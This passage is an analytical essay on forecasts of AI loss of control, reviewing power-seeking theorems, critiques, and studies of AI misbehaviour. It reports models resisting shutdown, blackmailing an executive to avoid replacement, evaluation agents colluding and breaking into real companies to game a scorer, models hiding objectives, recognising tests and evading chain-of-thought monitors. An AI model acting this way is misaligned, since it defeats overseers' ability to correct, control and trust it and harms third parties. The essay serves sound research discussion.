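Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file their tax returns, but most file them because doing so avoids trouble that would interfere with almost anything else they want. He expected the method to work better for smarter agents, since they are more likely to notice what would help them. He cautioned that although we could predict that a superintelligence would pursue these five things, it might do so in ways that would never occur to us, which is another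 case of Vingean uncertainty.

He also gave exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain, or because storing a complicated goal takes too many resources. If it has rivals of similar power, strategic considerations could change its reasons in ways he said nobody fully understood. The forecast is therefore firmest for a single agent without serious rivals, and weaker for Vinge's world of merging minds.

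### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove a version of the thesis mathematically. They used Markov decision processes, simple models of an agent acting in a world. The world is in one of a finite number of states, and the agent's action determines the next state, possibly with some chance involved. A reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, where each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate γ between 0 and 1.

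They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)]$$

where V* is the total reward that the best policy can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the starting state, because the agent had no control over where it started. The fraction in front converts a total into an average per step, and E takes the average over many possible reward functions. Power in this sense is the ability to do well at a wide range of goals.

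Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in one state forever, so on average it gets 1/2 per step. An agent that can stay in whichever of two states it prefers gets the larger of two random numbers, which averages 2/3. With nine such states, the average would be 9/10. An agent with more options therefore has more power, whichever state turns out to have the highest reward.

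The theorems don't depend on rewards being random. Turner and colleagues take any reward function, rearrange its values among the states in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting functions favour each action. Suppose an agent can stay forever in one of three states, shutdown and two others, and that the rewards are 3, 1 and 0. These rewards can be assigned in six ways. Shutdown gets the 3 in two of them, so an agent that maximises its long-run average reward would avoid shutdown in the other four.

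With n alternatives to shutdown, the share of reward functions that favour shutdown is 1/(n + 1). In one small example, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raises the guaranteed share that avoid shutdown from a half to three-quarters. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for the video-game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

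The theorems are valid, but they prove less than the title of the 2019 paper may suggest. The same result implies that a robot will tend not to stay forever in any particular spot on the floor, because there are many other spots and one of them is probably better. Shutdown is special only because the agent can't leave it. The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally in a finite world, but even superhuman AI systems rarely act optimally. And they count every reassignment of the rewards equally, although developers try to choose good rewards and don't pick them at random.

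Turner and colleagues acknowledged these limits. They expected the main conclusions to generalise, and conjectured that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But a forecast of loss of control depends most on the step from seeking power to disempowering others, and they wrote that they did not yet formally understand whether or when that would happen.

### Gallow's random desires

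In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested the thesis of instrumental convergence with a different model and found much less convergence. He begins with a gap in Bostrom's wording, between the claim that resources would be useful and the claim that agents will probably pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he isn't trying to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to improve its mind first, since that would delay the milk.

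Gallow then imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we know nothing about. He gives every possible world a number for how much Sia likes it, draws these numbers at random, and asks whether she is more likely than chance to choose some kinds of action. He finds three biases:

- She prefers choices that leave less to luck. Suppose she can have either of two certain outcomes or a coin toss between two others, and values each outcome at random between 0 and 1. The coin toss is best only about 29 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if all three options did equally well, because averaging two outcomes makes an extremely good value rarer.
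- She prefers to keep her desires as they are, as Bostrom said.
- She prefers actions that leave her more choices later.

The bias towards more choices resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or better thinking, and concludes that his results give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

His conclusion depends on how he samples Sia's desires. In his model, how much she likes one world is independent of how much she likes any other. If she loves a world with a million paperclips, she is no more likely to love one with a million and one. In real life, agents usually value similar outcomes similarly, and resources are useful largely because they provide more of what an agent already likes. His model therefore leaves out the main reason to want resources.

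Gallow replied to his critics that he had chosen the most natural probability distribution over goals he could find. He asked them to name a better one if his was the wrong way to interpret the claim that most goals favour seeking power. This is a fair request, because "most goals" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how likely each goal is. For real AI systems, that depends on training, which neither model represents.

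Other philosophers have disputed different steps. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that being rational about means doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If so, a rational AI system might let people change its goals, despite the bias toward preserving them that Gallow confirmed. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom needs an account of what promoting a goal means, and questions whether the existing accounts support his conclusion that AI is dangerous.

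### How much power would an agent take?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would be useful for many goals, but argues that predicting a catastrophe requires a much stronger claim: that many kinds of agent would pursue power so far that humanity would permanently lose its own. He gives the example that money is useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict that an AI system would do the equivalent, we have to assume that it cares very little about such things or cares more about something else.

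He also attacks the theorems directly. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. Since Dreamland has more states than the rest of the world, the theorems now imply that most reward functions favour going there. Either we can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, or a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, in which case we can predict little about what the agent will do by counting states.

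Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about an agent's actual values by considering how they could be rearranged. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most rearrangements of his values would make him a criminal, but this doesn't mean that he came close to becoming one.

Both objections work against predictions that rest on counting. They don't affect the argument about Omohundro's robot, which would stay out of Dreamland because it can't play chess there. That argument requires only one system that has a goal extending into the future and cares about too little else. Whether training produces such systems is a separate question, and the comparison with Thorstad's upbringing assumes a favourable answer.

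The outcome Thorstad disputes is also more extreme than loss of control. A system that prevents its operators from correcting it has caused a loss of control even if it has no goal of ruling the world and even if people later regain control. His demand for a stronger argument therefore weakens confident forecasts of the end state more than it weakens the forecast of loss of control.

### When training rewards the wrong thing

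Developers can rarely measure exactly what they want, so they reward a measurable proxy that usually goes along with it. In an example that Thorstad cites, researchers rewarded an agent for minimizing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Omohundro had described the same failure in 2008, pointing out that a chess robot whose goal is to maximize its win counter can raise the counter without playing.

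A system can learn the wrong goal from a perfectly accurate reward. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in an environment where collecting keys helped it open more chests. In places with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, and destroyed the forest when it moved to a place where trees were scarce.

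In both kinds of case, we can predict the general failure without predicting the details. Someone who knows that a reward is only a proxy can expect a sufficiently capable system to find ways to get the reward without doing the task, even if they would never have thought of the bucket. People can still take the bucket away, so this isn't yet a loss of control. It becomes one if correcting the system would lower its score and the system can prevent the correction. Omohundro's argument about shutdown then applies to the proxy-seeking system.

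Thorstad replies that most of these examples involve very simple systems, and that none comes close to the kind of failure that would lead an AI system to disempower humanity. He tried an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence with the goal of curing cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test treatments. Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would do this. It refused and explained why this would be wrong.

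The answer shows that the model understood the moral problem, but it is weak evidence of what a more powerful system would do. Thorstad himself notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have no reason to say so.

### Did early writers expect AI to misunderstand us?

Language models understand human values much better than some early writing on AI risk would suggest. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a machine that makes any outcome you specify more likely. You ask it to get your mother out of a burning building, and it blows up the building, which gets her out but kills her. He argued that no short description of the wish would include everything you care about.

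Matthew Barnett, in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument* (2023), argued that GPT-4 had made this problem look much easier because it could tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as most people. In his view, this gave developers something close to the usable description of human values that had seemed so hard to write. He claimed that people worried about AI should have become more optimistic, because one part of the problem had turned out easier than they had suggested. He did not claim that Yudkowsky had expected a superintelligence to misunderstand what people want.

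Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part is making it act on them. The written record supports them. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom discussed an AI system whose goal is to make people happy, and which puts electrodes in their brains to achieve it. He wrote that the system may well understand that its programmers meant something else, but its goal is to make people happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

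But Barnett also has a point. In 2012 Bostrom wrote that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, than one with human-like values and dispositions. So far, almost the opposite has happened. The most general systems learned from vast amounts of human writing and can discuss kindness and fairness at length, while nobody has built a similarly general system whose only goal is something like counting sand. This counts against the picture of AI as a literal-minded genie, in which the danger comes mostly from badly worded wishes, though it doesn't establish that the models share the values they describe.

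### Easy calls and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), make the most confident version of the forecast. They distinguish easy calls, which anyone with the right understanding can make, from hard calls, which depend on details that nobody can work out. For example, you can't predict the winning lottery numbers, but you can be almost certain that your ticket will lose. They think where the path to superintelligence leads is an easy call, though the path itself is a hard one. Their story about an AI called Sable that takes over the world is meant only to illustrate how this could happen.

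They argue for the end state roughly as follows. Developers train AI systems without understanding the result well enough to choose its goals. The system picks up preferences that went along with success in training. Humans similarly acquired a taste for sweet food because sugar was once a good source of energy, and then invented sweeteners that provide almost no energy. Once the system is powerful enough to get what it prefers, the best way to satisfy its strange preferences will almost certainly not include people. A superintelligence would also win any conflict. They conclude that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods, everyone will die.

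In a 2025 review, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book moves too quickly from imperfect alignment, where a system's goals don't fully match what people want, to catastrophe. He argued that an AI system's preferences might differ somewhat from ours without giving it a reason to kill us. He also thought the comparison with evolution underrates developers. Unlike evolution, they can inspect their systems, test them in many situations and change the training when they dislike the result.

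Clara Collier raised a different objection in *More Was Possible*, her 2025 review for the magazine *Asterisk*. Yudkowsky and Soares say humanity gets only one attempt, because nothing learned from weaker systems will carry over to the first system that could kill us. She argued that this claim assumes a sudden jump in capability, and that the book does little to defend that assumption. If systems improve gradually, people can learn from failures they survive.

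A lottery ticket's result is also easier to predict than the outcome the book forecasts. We can be confident that a ticket will lose because we know how many combinations there are and that each is equally likely. Nobody knows how likely training is to produce each kind of preference, so "almost all possible goals are bad for us" has the same weakness as the counts of Turner and Gallow. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that they rely on how training works, not on a random draw. That is the right kind of argument, but it makes the easy call an empirical claim about training, which experiments can support or undermine.

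### Experiments on shutdown and blackmail

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of the nonprofit Palisade Research tested Omohundro's prediction about shutdown almost literally. They gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that their computer would shut down before they could finish. In early runs, OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 attempts. When explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100. In later experiments with more models, the highest rate of interference was 97 percent.

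These rates depended heavily on the prompt, including how clearly it told the models to allow the shutdown, where this instruction appeared, and how strongly the text suggested that their survival was at stake. Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025) that the models had faced conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to let themselves be shut down. In their tests, resistance disappeared once the prompt stated that allowing the shutdown took priority.

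Their finding makes it unlikely that the models they tested had a strong wish to survive. But Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on such a wish. His robot resists only because it can't finish its task once it is off, and a model that interferes with a shutdown to complete some maths problems does roughly the same. A simpler explanation may be that training on maths and programming rewards models for getting past obstacles, and the shutdown was one more. In that case, resistance is a habit from training and could disappear if developers reward something else.

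Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested what 16 models from several companies do when their goals conflict with their employer's. The models were placed in simulated firms, where they could read and send emails. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and that he was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent.

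Some models acknowledged that blackmail was wrong before they did it. This is the best available answer to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, because it shows that a model can give the correct moral reasons and still act against them. Telling the models not to do such things made blackmail much less common but did not eliminate it. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of the runs where it said the scenario was real, and in about 7 percent of those where it said the scenario was a test.

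In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues criticised research of this type by comparing it with experiments from the 1960s and 1970s in which researchers taught apes to sign. Those researchers were eager to find language and read too much into striking anecdotes. Summerfield and colleagues argued that studies of AI "scheming" also often rely on anecdotes, lack proper control conditions and a clear theory, and describe models in words that assume human motives. When researchers write a scenario in which blackmail is the obvious next step, a model trained on many such stories may produce blackmail only because it is continuing the story.

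The criticism applies to Anthropic's percentages more than to the study as a whole. Lynch and colleagues did vary the conditions, and found that harmful behaviour became rare when they removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals. They also admitted that the scenarios were artificial, left the models few other options, and had no known counterpart in real use. A rate of 96 percent in a scenario designed to elicit harmful behaviour is not an estimate of how often it would happen in an ordinary office. The study does show that developers had not trained this behaviour out of their models by mid-2025.

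### The attack on Hugging Face

Something similar happened outside a simulation between 11 and 13 July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

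METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, and less by stealing the answers. This fits the prediction about proxies well, because the evaluation was supposed to measure skill at the assigned tasks and the agents turned their attention to the scoring, as Omohundro's chess robot might turn to its counter. In the same talk, Omohundro also predicted that such a robot would break into other machines, although he expected it to do so to copy itself.

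Broad predictions are easy to fit to events afterwards, but this one would have gained no support if the agents had failed at their tasks and stopped, or had attacked only the targets they were given. Instead, they attacked a real company without being asked to, apparently to score better, and no researcher had written a story to lead them there. That makes the incident better evidence than the blackmail experiment. But it is one incident, in an evaluation that asked the agents to practise hacking, so it is weak evidence about systems that do ordinary work.

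It was also a limited loss of control. For about a week, OpenAI did not know that its agents had probably carried out the attack, so nobody could correct them for it. Once the company knew, it could act against them. Nothing in METR's account of the agents' motives suggests that they were trying to gain lasting power or escape shutdown. The theory of instrumental convergence predicts that behavior in more capable systems with longer-term goals.

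Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during evaluations since April, Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches are harder to interpret because the evaluations were misconfigured, and a model that attacked a real company as a result may not have been trying to exceed its instructions.

The most surprising feature of the Hugging Face attack was the number of agents that worked together. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Earlier writers had described something like this only in general terms. Bostrom described populations of software agents that swap memories and skills, and *AI 2027* describes hundreds of thousands of copies of one model working together and eventually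 plotting against their developer. Neither describes agents in separate tests finding one another and working together over a scoring system. The general prediction gave good reason to watch for agents that tampered with their scores, but little reason to look for a message board.

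## Loss of interpretability as a predicted failure

To judge what had motivated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, METR studied their reasoning as well as their actions. Such an investigation requires interpretability, the degree to which people can tell why an AI system does what it does. Losing interpretability would not hurt anyone directly, but people might then fail to notice that a system has the wrong goal until it causes damage, which makes a loss of control more likely.

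People may stop understanding the computation inside a model, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, or the work it produces. They can stop understanding one of these and still understand the others. For example, a programmer may understand every line of code a model wrote without knowing how the model came up with it. Anyone who predicts that AI will become incomprehensible therefore needs to specify which of the three they mean and what would prove them wrong.

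### Inside the model

Developers choose an AI model's general design and training data, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model performs well. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared this to growing a plant. A gardener provides water, sunlight and a trellis, but can't predict the plant's exact shape and would struggle to explain that shape afterwards.

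Researchers have made some progress in reading the numbers inside a model. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, which are combinations of neurons that together represent one concept. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found about 3 percent at most. Researchers have also traced how some features work together. If someone asks a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates the one for Texas, which then helps to activate the one for Austin.

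Amodei described a race between interpretability research and the growing power of AI. He would bet strongly that within five to ten years, people will be able to scan even a very advanced model and reliably diagnose its problems, much as doctors use an MRI. But he also thought that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, which could be years before such scans are possible. Anthropic's official goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which was more ambitious than his bet.

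Faster AI progress would widen this gap because powerful models would arrive sooner, but the study of them would not necessarily speed up. The time between models would also shrink, leaving researchers less time to study each one before the next appears. If they need a year to understand a model and a new one appears every four months, the newest model they understand will always be three generations old. This assumes that they have to start again with each model. If their tools carry over, they may not fall behind at all.

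Audits can test the prediction. Anthropic once had one team introduce a problem into a model, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and asked several other teams to find it. More than one succeeded, and some made good use of interpretability tools. If the prediction is right, auditors using these tools should find a smaller share of planted problems as models become more capable. If they still find most of them in the best models of 2027, the prediction has failed, at least for the kinds of problem that people think to plant.

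A result from July 2026 favours the optimists. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a tool called the Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is ready to say but may never say. A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer ℓ and each position t in the text, it holds a long list of numbers, h. The lens measures how a small change in those numbers would affect the numbers in the final layer, both at that position and later in the text:

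$$J_\ell = E\left[\partial h_{\text{final},t'}/\partial h_{\ell,t}\right]$$

Here t′ is the same position or a later one, and E is the average over positions and a thousand text samples. Researchers multiply the numbers they want to read by J, then apply the model's own last step, which turns numbers into scores for words. Averaging picks out concepts the model could talk about in many contexts, not just the word it is about to produce.

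In one example, a user mentions having taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose. While the model is still reading the sentence, the lens shows "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". In a more demanding test, Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that graded it, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words even when the user asked for 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a version of the model without the hidden objective, and an older tool found neither word in the model with the objective.

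This is the kind of discovery Amodei hoped for, but the test was easier than a real audit. The researchers knew what the model was hiding, so they knew which words to count. An auditor without that knowledge would have to notice "reward" in a list of mostly ordinary words like "assistant" and "chat". The lens also works best for concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and most of the model's features lie outside the part the lens reads. When the researchers suppressed that part, the model still spoke fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. The lens may therefore be better at exposing a deliberate plan than a bad habit. Outsiders can at least check the method, since Hugging Face's *J-Space* shows how to reproduce a small example on an open model.

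### Models that recognise a test

Some people doubt that we need to see inside models. VentureBeat reports a warning against the "fallacy of inscrutability", the idea that nobody can responsibly use or regulate a system without fully understanding its internals. We judge most technologies by whether they work reliably under real conditions. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked.

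This is a good reason not to demand complete understanding. But an AI model, unlike aspirin, may act differently because it is being tested. In Anthropic's blackmail experiment, Claude Opus 4 behaved much worse when it said the scenario was real than when it said it was being tested. Gurnee and colleagues found that models can also recognise a test without saying so. During some safety evaluations, the lens showed words like "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had not shown before. A good score on a safety test may therefore partly reflect that the model knew it was being tested.

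More capable models should be better at recognising tests, because they are better at noticing details that don't fit. Developers can respond by making tests more realistic, so the outcome depends on whether models' recognition or the tests' realism improves faster. The prediction is that tests will become a worse guide to how models behave in ordinary use. This prediction would be wrong if removing models' recognition of tests changed their behaviour less with each new generation.

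### Reasoning that people can read

Developers often learn from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, that the model suspects it is being tested. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, explain why this text is so informative and why it may not remain so. The paper is unusual because its authors include researchers from the rival companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

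Nearly all leading models use the transformer design. A transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each word, which limits how many steps of reasoning it can take per word. If a problem needs more steps, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in, using the text as working memory. So if a harmful plan requires long reasoning, some of that reasoning has to appear in the text. People can usually read it because the model learned to use language from human writing.

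Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could do without writing it down. Some have written "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in their training. Training has put little pressure on models to hide such reasoning, because developers have mostly rewarded them for the final answer, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

Korbak and colleagues named several changes that could make a model's written reasoning less informative. As models learn more from whether their answers are right and less from human writing, their reasoning may drift away from ordinary language. Developers may start to reward reasoning that is short or inoffensive, and the model may then write what earns the reward instead of describing how it reaches its decisions. Rewarding only the final answer for polish can also affect the reasoning, because the same parts of the model produce both. Finally, new designs may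 let a model reason for longer internally, so that it needs to write less down.

Faster progress makes each of these changes more likely. A company in a race has strong reasons to adopt whatever makes its models better or cheaper, and readable reasoning is only a by-product. The prediction is that written reasoning will become less useful for detecting misbehaviour as models improve. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers an inexpensive way to track part of this, by having a language model grade whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it includes every step needed to reach the answer. If these grades stayed level over several generations of models, and monitors caught as much misbehaviour as before, the prediction would be wrong.

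The evidence so far supports this prediction. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. It sometimes avoided detection in tests where OpenAI instructed it to do so. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

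OpenAI also gave reasons not to be too alarmed. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. It found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text. The risk may therefore be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning, as the argument about working memory suggests. OpenAI considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

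The last figure is hard to interpret alongside the others. A model that behaves better should receive fewer flags, but so should a model whose misbehaviour is harder to see. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the improvement could come from misbehaviour being harder to see. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope, but the flags become weaker evidence as monitoring gets worse.

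Astra may also be an early case of the new designs that Korbak and colleagues worried about. Fortune (2026) describes concern over OpenAI's reported use of looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so allow more reasoning before the model writes anything. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, but they did not claim that it necessarily made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged OpenAI to lead efforts to create an industry-wide standard, because others might go further even if OpenAI doesn't.

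### Work that nobody reads

People could lose track of what AI produces even if every model were easy to understand, because there is too much of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it takes effect.

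The company reached its goal after ten months. By then, AI was writing about 90 percent of the changes. The total number of changes had grown 3.1-fold compared with early 2025, but the number of human reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

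People reviewed more code over this period, but the number of changes grew faster. The company later made 310 changes for every 100 it had made before. If we apply these percentages to those numbers, changes with a written comment from a reviewer rose from 39 to about 65, while changes without any human review rose from 11 to about 99.

If the loss of review was harmful, we might expect more of the new code to fail. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. AI-written changes also received about 9 percent more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20 percent longer to go from first human review to acceptance, so people had not started approving whatever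 the AI wrote.

Review therefore fell behind at this company, as predicted, but the predicted drop in quality did not appear during the study. The quality measures would miss problems that take years to appear, such as code that becomes hard to maintain. They also can't show whether anyone understood the code. A program may run perfectly for years even if nobody at the company can explain how it works, and this matters only when somebody needs to change it or find out what went wrong.

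Research faces a similar problem. Kostakos (2026) observes in *Ignore the Writing* that one author can now generate more plausible-looking manuscripts in a weekend than a conference subcommittee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects that AI will eventually both write and review the papers. For both code and research, the prediction would be wrong if people kept reviewing the same share of the work, as thoroughly as before, while AI multiplied the amount.

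### Can AI do the understanding for us?

All three predictions assume that human effort limits how much people can understand. But as AI progress produces more to read, it also makes AI better at helping people read it. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. They judged that 81.8 percent of the points raised only by AI reviewers were correct, so AI can find real problems that human reviewers miss.

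AI review also misses problems that humans find. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey of authors and committee members after the AAAI-26 conference tried out AI reviews. Of those who answered, 53.9 percent considered the reviews useful, but 49.4 percent thought the AI had overlooked points a human would probably have caught.

AI can also help to correct other AI systems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave teams of AI agents the job of reducing ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and flattery. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip and shared the result with the others. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method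 achieved:

$$\text{closed} = (\text{score} - \text{baseline})/(\text{optimum} - \text{baseline})$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over several benchmarks, so they gained nothing from a method that left even one benchmark unimproved. For each of the ten kinds of misbehaviour, their best method also helped on a benchmark they had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the ten, and the agents beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

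In an intelligence explosion, each AI system would need to help align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues tried this on a small scale by having Claude Sonnet 5 improve an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the unfinished version scored 65 percent on a safety audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after full safety training. This counts against the view that safety research must proceed at human speed while everything else accelerates.

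But a model that scores better on a test of deception may be just as opaque as before. Chen and colleagues tried to keep the research itself readable. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, and another AI compared the paper with the code. Even so, the agents produced 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them, and the methods became more complex as each run went on.

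*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, argues that relying on AI for alignment research could leave people confident that a dangerous system is safe, even if no AI deliberately misleads them. The researchers are most concerned about tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people judge badly, such as deciding how much an experiment reveals about a future model. If developers train AI to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones people don't notice. Later experiments usually expose such mistakes in physics, but in AI safety a mistake could go unnoticed until a dangerous system is released.

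Bowkis and colleagues also warn that many pieces of AI research may share the same flaw. Suppose ten experiments each have a 50 percent chance of missing a model's hidden goal. If they fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is about 1 in 1,000. But if there is a 10 percent chance that all ten share a false assumption that would make them miss it, the total chance is about 1 in 10. People who treat the experiments as independent would underestimate the risk about a hundredfold.

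Some evidence already suggests that AI systems make similar judgments. In the study with 45 scientists, pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 3.4 percent for pairs of humans. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both as their researcher and to check whether the researcher had cheated. The checker found cheating in 2.4 percent of the runs, but it probably shares any blind spots the researcher has. Using models from different developers should reduce this problem, though many of them are trained on similar data.

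The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Chen and colleagues worked on misbehaviour that existing benchmarks can measure, and they accept that their results may not apply to research that is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI can do well where success is clear. The remaining dispute is over how much of the work needed to keep a superintelligence safe will be measurable.

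Relying on AI helpers therefore replaces the question of whether people understand a system with the question of whether they can trust the helpers. The second question may be easier to answer, because people who can confirm a flaw don't need to know how a helper found it. But each generation of AI would help to certify the next, so mistakes could build up. If each certification had a 95 percent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that ten in a row were all right would be only about 60 percent. Shorter generations would mean more certifications each year.

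Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI on research problems that people solved after the model's training data ended. The testers would know the right answers and the model would not, so they could measure how often its judgment is sound and whether reviewers catch its mistakes. However, this would only measure how well the model does on problems that people have solved without its help.

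## Loss of reversibility as a predicted failure

Reversibility is the degree to which people can undo a bad development after they notice it. For example, people who wrongly trust an AI system can often still repair the damage by withdrawing the system, correcting it or changing how they use it. Predicting a loss of reversibility means predicting that people will respond too late. This forecast compares the speed of the development with the speed of the response, so it can be right even if nobody foresees what the development will be.

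### The race against permanence

To undo a development, people have to notice it, decide what to do and then do it. They succeed if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{permanent}}$$

where the right side is the time from the start of the development to the point after which nobody can undo it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had something like this in mind when he argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up.

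Suppose a government needs six months to respond to a harmful use of AI: two to notice it, three to agree on a remedy and one to apply it. Suppose also that the harm becomes permanent once AI systems are ten times as capable as they were when the harm began.

| Capability doubles every | Growth during the six-month response | Time until tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.8 times | 23 months |
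| 4 months | 2.8 times | 13 months |
| 1 month | 64 times | 3.3 months |

At the two slower rates, the government acts months before the harm becomes permanent. If capability doubles every month, the harm becomes permanent while the government is still debating the remedy, and by the time it acts, the systems are 64 times as capable as when it first became concerned.

METR's time horizons have recently doubled about every four months, but they measure the length of task a system can complete, not how hard the system is to remove. The tenfold threshold is also invented, and the real one would differ from case to case. If someone steals a copy of an AI model, the developer may never get it back, however slowly capability is growing, whereas a bad law may stay easy to repeal for decades.

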